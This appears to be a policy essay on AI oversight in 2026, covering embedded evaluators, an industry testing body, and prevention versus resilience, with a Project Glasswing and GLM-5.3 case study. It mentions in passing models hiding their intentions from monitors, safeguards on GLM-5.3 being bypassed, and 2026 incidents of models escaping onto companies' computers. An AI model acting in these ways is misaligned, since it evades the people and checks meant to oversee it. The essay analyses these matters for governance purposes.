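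Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives further terms, including the team's size. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

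| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
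| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator tell readers about the limits? | Yes, including whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Yes | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

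The difference in access to staff may matter most. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so.

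Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to the employee-like access Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge, though it had plausibly met the White House accord. That verdict is fair, since OpenAI kept part of a promise within about two months and its announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

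METR's first detailed findings from inside Anthropic show what such access can achieve and what its limits are. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

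Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a real concern if the aim is to slow the race. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the rule it announced in October allows redactions only in narrow categories. The work began in August, so it may have run under older terms. The next report should show whether Anthropic follows the narrower rule in practice.

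### Are the evaluators too close?

If readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that they should not trust METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts free use of the companies' models but no cash. SE Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, although some of that account is conjecture. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

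METR's conduct so far counts against the strongest form of this charge. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR published its doubts about the research threshold, and the extent of the redactions, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. An evaluator that wanted to protect its friends could have waited. Social ties are more likely, though, to affect which questions people ask than whether they publish an awkward answer, and outsiders can't see which questions METR didn't ask.

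SE Gyges's most persuasive point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is misleading because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. OpenAI's arrangement has the same weakness, because OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant extra access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

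Bringing in large professional firms would help with staffing but not necessarily with independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that build it. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

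Even perfectly independent evaluators would face a more basic problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standard safety claims that someone could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with specific claims. Apollo will test four at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. Specific claims make failure easier to recognise, but a model that hides its intentions well could still pass.

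### A standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more permanent arrangement in July 2026. He wants an American-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release, Rubio-Licht notes, citing CNN.

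Such a body could address several of the problems with embedded evaluators. It could apply the same tests to every company and fund the work with fees from all its members, so no single company could punish it for a bad result. Rivals would also be more likely to believe a common test than each other's reports, and the pacing game requires them to believe the results.

Its power over a company that failed a test would depend on the law. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A voluntary AI body could also expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, including a duty for companies to fix the faults the testers find. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to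 creating that duty of the proposals now before Congress, because it would require models to meet government standards before companies could use or sell them.

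## Has advocacy moved from prevention to resilience?

American regulators and outside evaluators can reach only some of the companies that build advanced AI. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that is good at breaking into computers. Anyone can download it, and no government can recall the copies. People who expect more releases like this want society to build resilience, the ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harm by existing AI systems. Prevention aims to stop people from building or releasing dangerous systems.

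If safety advocates have moved from prevention to resilience, they may think resilience works better, or they may have given up on getting anyone to stop.

### The case for preparing

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, break the path from an AI system to a disaster into five steps. Someone develops a dangerous ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Prevention acts on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the spread of AI as given and acts on the other three. For terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, the suggestions include:

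| Aim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid the attack | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defend against it | AI tools that find and patch flaws in the grid's software |
| Remedy the damage | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid |

As AI changes, society has to keep forecasting new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeat that cycle.

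The main argument for adaptation is that any given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that restricted everything above a fixed level of ability would have to cover more developers every year, including smaller ones.

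In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner makes the same point by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a model first has a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner therefore supports some prevention, as long as its purpose is to gain time.

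In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further by rejecting policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They think such policies are nearly impossible to enforce and leave society dependent on a single barrier. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also cautiously favour open models, to keep power over AI from ending up with a few companies.

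Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates "d/acc", or decentralised defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtering and open-source vaccines, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics concerned about AI safety replied that superintelligence might be only a few years away, so speeding up defensive technologies would not be enough without also slowing down dangerous ones.

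Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) calls this the most compelling objection to his idea. He answered that people should be legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. This would restrict AI development far more than any pause a company has tried.

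### From first model to free download

Hacking provides a complete example of an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build sophisticated attacks on its own. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the partners.

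The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. This showed where the work got stuck:

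| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some unchecked at their request | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

At the confirmation rate so far, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious. Maintainers would have had to patch more than 270 a week to fix them all before GLM-5.3 became available 14 weeks later. They had patched 75 in total, and several had asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

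Companies that were fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic partly answered him in its update. Researchers normally keep a flaw private for 90 days so that users have time to install a fix, and most of that period remained. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but outsiders still could not verify Anthropic's totals.

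Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model first. The extra time did not produce strong protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor. The American government's testing centre also examined the model and rated it the most capable open model for hacking.

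The buffer had lasted less than five months. Other measurements give similar figures. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag between the best closed and open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, which suggests that the model may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. The American centre, CAISI (2026), found that Z.ai's previous model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

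Defenders then ran into a problem that finding more flaws does not solve, because the repairs themselves can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox repair before the update reaches users, so attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that worked against six recent Firefox releases and could read any file on a user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page. Every flaw that Glasswing helps to fix can therefore give attackers a clue, unless developers also shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

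Some people called a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October "Black October". Shortly before it, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

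He is right that the worst predictions have not come true so far. But GLM-5.3 arrived after some of the world's largest software companies had spent months on repairs. September's relative calm is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, and it may show that the buffer was useful.

### Following the money

The largest sums for resilience come from AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

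| Source | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, shared with health research | No timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in resilience grants | Being finalised in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits for using its model | Committed for Glasswing |
| Anthropic | $4 million for open-source security | Donations announced with Glasswing |

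The $25 billion headline figure is the least informative. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported that the Foundation had not said how fast it would spend the money, and nobody outside the Foundation knows how much will go to resilience. Anthropic's credits pay for its own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value.

The meaning of "resilience" has also broadened. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, lists four areas for the Foundation's programme: biology, cybersecurity, young people's use of AI, and the safety of AI models. The last includes research on keeping models under human control, which most people would call prevention. Some of the $130 million may therefore go to prevention work, which resilience is supposed to be replacing.

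Still, Zaremba describes a change of mind. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He also signed the 2025 call for international red lines, so he evidently did not see prevention and resilience as alternatives.

Smaller programmes also suggest a shift towards resilience. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin's first essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology.

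Governments have done less. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor called the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. Preparing schools, hospitals and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly, which tempts even people who think resilience would work better.

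The work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is hard to classify as either prevention or resilience, although its 2025 change of name from "Safety" to "Security" looks like a move towards resilience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers what models can do in biology, chemistry and hacking, and how long they can work without human help. Defenders can use these measurements to see how much time they have to prepare, and a regulator could use them to decide when to block a model.

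### Did the campaigners change course?

The main public campaigns have not moved to resilience. From the 2023 letter to the employees' letter of July 2026, their demands were all about prevention, and the Future of Life Institute's demands became stricter.

Prevention also gained powerful supporters in the autumn of 2026, among the heads of the leading companies and in Congress. If advocates had given up on prevention, it would probably have faded from the debate in the months after GLM-5.3's release.

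This evidence suggests that resilience work has grown alongside prevention rather than replacing it. Resilience has attracted new money and more attention, mostly from companies, researchers and funders, while campaigners have kept asking for limits. No one has published how much the field spends on each aim, so the balance could have shifted without anyone being able to show it.

### Broken promises or cheaper models?

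Most of the arguments for resilience appeared before the promises failed, which suggests that missed red lines did not push people towards it. Buterin wrote his first essay on the subject in late 2023. Bernardi and colleagues published their paper in May 2024, the month companies made their promises in Seoul and nine months before the first of those promises came due.

They also give different reasons. Toner, like Bernardi and colleagues, bases her argument on falling costs and the spread of models, and both arguments would hold even if every American company had kept its word. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* names two turning points. The Chinese company DeepSeek built an advanced open model cheaply, and Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris undercut hopes for a joint international approach to safety.

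Broken promises probably strengthened the case for resilience but did not start it. Preparing for what companies release becomes more worthwhile as they become less likely to stop. GLM-5.3 comes closest to directly linking a broken promise to the case for resilience. Two months before announcing the model, Z.ai had still not published the danger thresholds it promised at Seoul. A published threshold for hacking might have led to a longer delay or better safeguards, though Z.ai would have written the threshold itself.

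### The problem of losing control

Resilience is least convincing as an answer to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals and terrorists using new tools but none with machines more capable than they are. For this reason, Toner limits her argument to misuse.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures including human approval for important decisions, audits, and agencies that can remove a harmful AI system from a position of power. These measures suit the danger their paper describes, in which institutions gradually hand over more decisions because AI seems efficient. They would help much less against a system that hid its intentions or copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

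Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that behaved badly would fail early. The escapes of 2026 weaken this argument, because the models reached real companies' computers although nobody had decided to trust them with access. But people noticed the escapes and repaired the gaps, much as engineers do after other accidents, which supports the argument.

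The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that their policies may be right but rejects the reasoning behind them. AI may change society gradually at first, but that does not mean it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Prevention and resilience conflict most directly over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But a new policy can restrict only models that haven't been released yet. If GLM-5.3 had turned out to be uncontrollable as well as good at hacking, a new policy in September would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

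Most other resilience measures carry no such risk. Backup power for hospitals is useful whether a criminal, a storm or an escaped AI system causes the blackout.

### What climate policy suggests

People who want prevention may also worry that preparing for harm makes it easier to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor say one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI developers. That gives companies a reason to encourage it, since they can choose to fund it and look responsible without delaying a product.

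It is also harder to tell when a resilience programme has failed. A company that promises to stop at a threshold and carries on has broken its word, but "making society more resilient" has no obvious point of failure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to define the capacities that help a society cope with a specific shock and find ways to measure them. Until governments adopt something like this, the most useful figures are concrete ones such as the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched.

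Climate policy went through the same argument. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. Many campaigners feared that talk of sea walls and hardier crops would take the pressure off governments to cut emissions. Adaptation still gained acceptance as it became clear that some warming was unavoidable. The 2015 Paris Agreement set goals for both cutting emissions and adapting to warming.

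Governments did not abandon efforts to prevent climate change when they accepted the need to adapt to it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, still the smaller share after decades of debate. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how fast emissions would have fallen if governments had refused to discuss adaptation.

Governments also had a reason to neglect prevention that was unrelated to adaptation. A town that builds a sea wall gets the protection it pays for, while a country that cuts emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Similarly, a bank that repairs its software protects itself, but a company that pauses AI development alone bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. If companies keep refusing to pause, this imbalance will probably be a bigger reason than spending on resilience.

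The comparison is weakest on timing. Warming builds up over decades, so governments can see part of the damage and adjust. The defenders in Project Glasswing had less than five months, and a serious loss of control might leave no chance to learn from the first failure.

Preparing can also make it reasonable to do less prevention. In an invented example, society faces a 30 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack that would do $100 billion of damage. Restricting AI models would cost $12 billion and reduce the chance to 10 percent. That would avoid $20 billion of expected damage, so the restriction is worth it. If better defences halved the damage from any attack, the restriction would avoid only $10 billion of expected damage, which is less than it costs.

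But the same restriction might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which the defences don't reduce. If that benefit is worth another $5 billion, the restriction is worth $15 billion in total, and society should keep it even if hospitals and banks have become harder to hack.
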